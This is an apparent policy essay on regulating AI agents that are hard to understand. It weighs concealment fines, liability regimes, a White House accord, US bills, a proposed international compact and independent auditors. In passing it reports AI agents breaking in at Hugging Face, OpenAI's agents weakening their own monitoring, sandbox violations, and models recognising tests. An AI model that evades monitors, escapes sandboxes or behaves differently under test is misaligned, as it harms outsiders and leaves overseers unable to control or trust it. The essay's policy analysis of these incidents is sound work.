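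A fine for concealment could encourage companies to report incidents. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that reporting an incident will cost a company $5 million in lawsuits, and that outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering it otherwise. If they do, the company pays the $5 million plus the fine. Hiding the incident is cheaper on average unless the fine exceeds $45 million. If outsiders had a 50% chance of discovering it, a fine of just over $5 million would be enough. This is one reason to give investigators access to records, even if they rarely use it.

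Requiring approval before release puts the burden of proof on the developer. But nobody can prove that a model lacks every dangerous ability, so the regulator must either accept incomplete evidence or approve nothing. It could reduce some of that uncertainty by approving a model for a small group before millions of people can use it. If 10,000 people each had ten conversations with the model, they would have about a 63% chance of seeing an ability that appears, on average, once in 100,000 conversations. However, a staged release wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI hadn't yet released the model.

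An advantage of liability is that it doesn't require anyone to foresee a particular ability or explain it afterwards. In June 2026 a German court held Google responsible for its AI search summaries (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The court rejected the defence that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI, and treated the summaries as the company's own statements. It could decide who was responsible without knowing how the model had produced a particular sentence.

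This works less well under the ordinary law of negligence, in which the injured person must usually show that the company didn't take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. A company could also argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable. That defence may be getting weaker, because since the summer of 2026 it has been hard for developers to claim they didn't know agents could behave unexpectedly. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that jurors may treat unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of poor safeguards.

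Strict liability holds a company responsible for the harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. It suits opaque systems fairly well, since the developer chose to run a system it didn't fully understand and is better placed than anyone else to study it. But no company can pay for more damage than it is worth. A firm worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion in damage could cover at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

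Some people want criminal penalties as well. Tech Policy Press argues that reports can describe what happened but can't mark it as wrongful, and several senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Companies are often criminally responsible for what employees do at work, but prosecutors would face a version of O'Keefe and Winter's problem because an AI agent isn't an employee whose guilt can pass to the company.

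### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December they agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

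Companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so some auditors may start without a finished standard to check against. Stan also points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding", so a company that misses a deadline mainly risks embarrassment.

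Before the accord, a coalition of advocacy groups argued that voluntary promises were inadequate. In a September letter to the Senate, the coalition asked for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. It also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups that signed the letter, published it (ARI, 2026).

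### Three bills and a compact

Three bills in Congress would go further than the accord. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who examines the models | How it could stop a dangerous model |
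|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditors hired by the companies | Through the companies' own controls |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block it, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | The government could block any model it judged unacceptably dangerous |

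The original FRONTIER Act also provided for transparency reports and incident reporting, according to Tech Policy Press. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as containing a new liability regime. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, even if nobody had asked the model to take them.

SAFE seems to fit the opacity reading best. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and the worst incidents of 2026 happened during internal use. The government could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which is probably the provision in these bills closest to what O'Keefe and Winter want. A developer whose agents did research that nobody could follow might then have to slow down or put people back in charge of the research.

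The bill's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency orders halting a model, but most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, it would grow about fourteenfold in that time. If the evaluators are also delayed, the Secretary may have emergency powers before having a reliable way to learn of an emergency.

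Any new regulator would also need permission to respond to dangers that Congress hadn't listed. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* explains that AI's unexpected capabilities make flexible, expert agencies especially useful. But since 2024, American courts have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so Congress would have to grant that flexibility explicitly.

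None of the three bills is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September. Companies are also promoting alternatives. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. Hashim thinks the draft might even make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

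Britain is trying to get an international agreement first. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office on 30 November, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The American proposals also include disclosure and independent checks, but in the compact these are so far only principles. The United States, a G20 member, opposes international regulation of AI, so a compact that every member can sign may not be very demanding.

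### Brains, medicines and other black boxes

One objection to these rules is that people already rely on many things they can't explain. Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI* notes that everyone has a brain with about 100 trillion connections that nobody else can inspect. People still trust one another enough to hire, marry and vote for each other.

Medicine is a closer comparison. People took aspirin for more than seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain, and nobody fully understands how general anaesthetics work. Regulators approve a drug mainly because trials show that it works and is safe enough. On this view, regulators should judge an AI model by its results too.

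Drug trials are informative because the pill sold in pharmacies is the same as the one tested, and a pill cannot detect that it is being tested. By contrast, AI models increasingly show signs of recognizing tests, and a new prompt or tool can change what they do. Drug companies must also show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and keep reporting side effects afterwards. The comparison with drugs therefore supports regulating AI by results, but also requiring approval before release and incident reports afterwards.

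The comparison with people is even weaker. Humans have thousands of years of practice at predicting other humans, whose brains are much like their own. An AI system, unlike an employee, can also be copied 10,000 times overnight.

American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) gives another reason for concern but overstates it in saying that people can't repair technology they don't understand. Anthropic greatly reduced sandbox violations between two versions of Claude Mythos without a full explanation of either. But developers who change a system they don't understand have trouble knowing whether they have fixed the fault or only hidden it, as Shone and Dunlap's work on unlearning suggests.

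### Performance and foreign rivals

Keeping models easy to monitor may limit their performance. In September, *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (Slashdot, 2026) relayed a report that GPT-6 Astra would use "recurrent depth", another name for the looped design. In *Red Alert*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) objected that making models harder to monitor was the opposite of what people needed, particularly since better monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But if the technique makes models more capable, a country that banned it could fall behind countries that allowed it.

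Some duties, such as keeping records, preserving a model after an incident and running an existing monitor, cost money but don't make the model less capable. The objection is strong only against limits on design or training, which governments could reserve for the riskiest uses. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) observes that potential harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes of its task. Governments could therefore require reasoning in readable text from an agent that controls part of a power grid, but not from a chatbot that suggests recipes.

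The FAS policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* uses competition with rivals as a reason to research how models work. It presents this research as a source of national advantage, because a government has to be able to trust the AI it uses in diplomacy or war. Models can reason from outdated facts, and attackers can extract secrets that the models have memorised. The argument is persuasive for military customers, who have a lot to lose from an unreliable system. It is less persuasive for a company choosing between a more capable model and one that is easier to understand, since much of the harm from an attack by its agents falls on other people.

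### Can auditors see more than developers?

If OpenAI can't satisfactorily explain why its agents weakened their own monitoring, an auditor who visits for a week probably can't either. Even with expert staff, METR and Redwood had to work mostly from what the agents had written. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

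However, an auditor can be useful without understanding a model better than its developer does. Anyone with access to the right settings could have found out that OpenAI's monitor of reasoning text wasn't running. Auditors can also check whether a company keeps its records, whether it tested the version it released and whether staff can shut an agent down. These checks concern people and procedures, so they don't require anyone to interpret the model's neurons.

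The auditors' independence is a more serious problem. Under the White House accord the companies hire their own auditors, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Government evaluators don't depend on the company for their pay, though they need its cooperation and may hope to work there one day. A regulator could also assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, which would keep outside expertise without letting companies choose who examines them.
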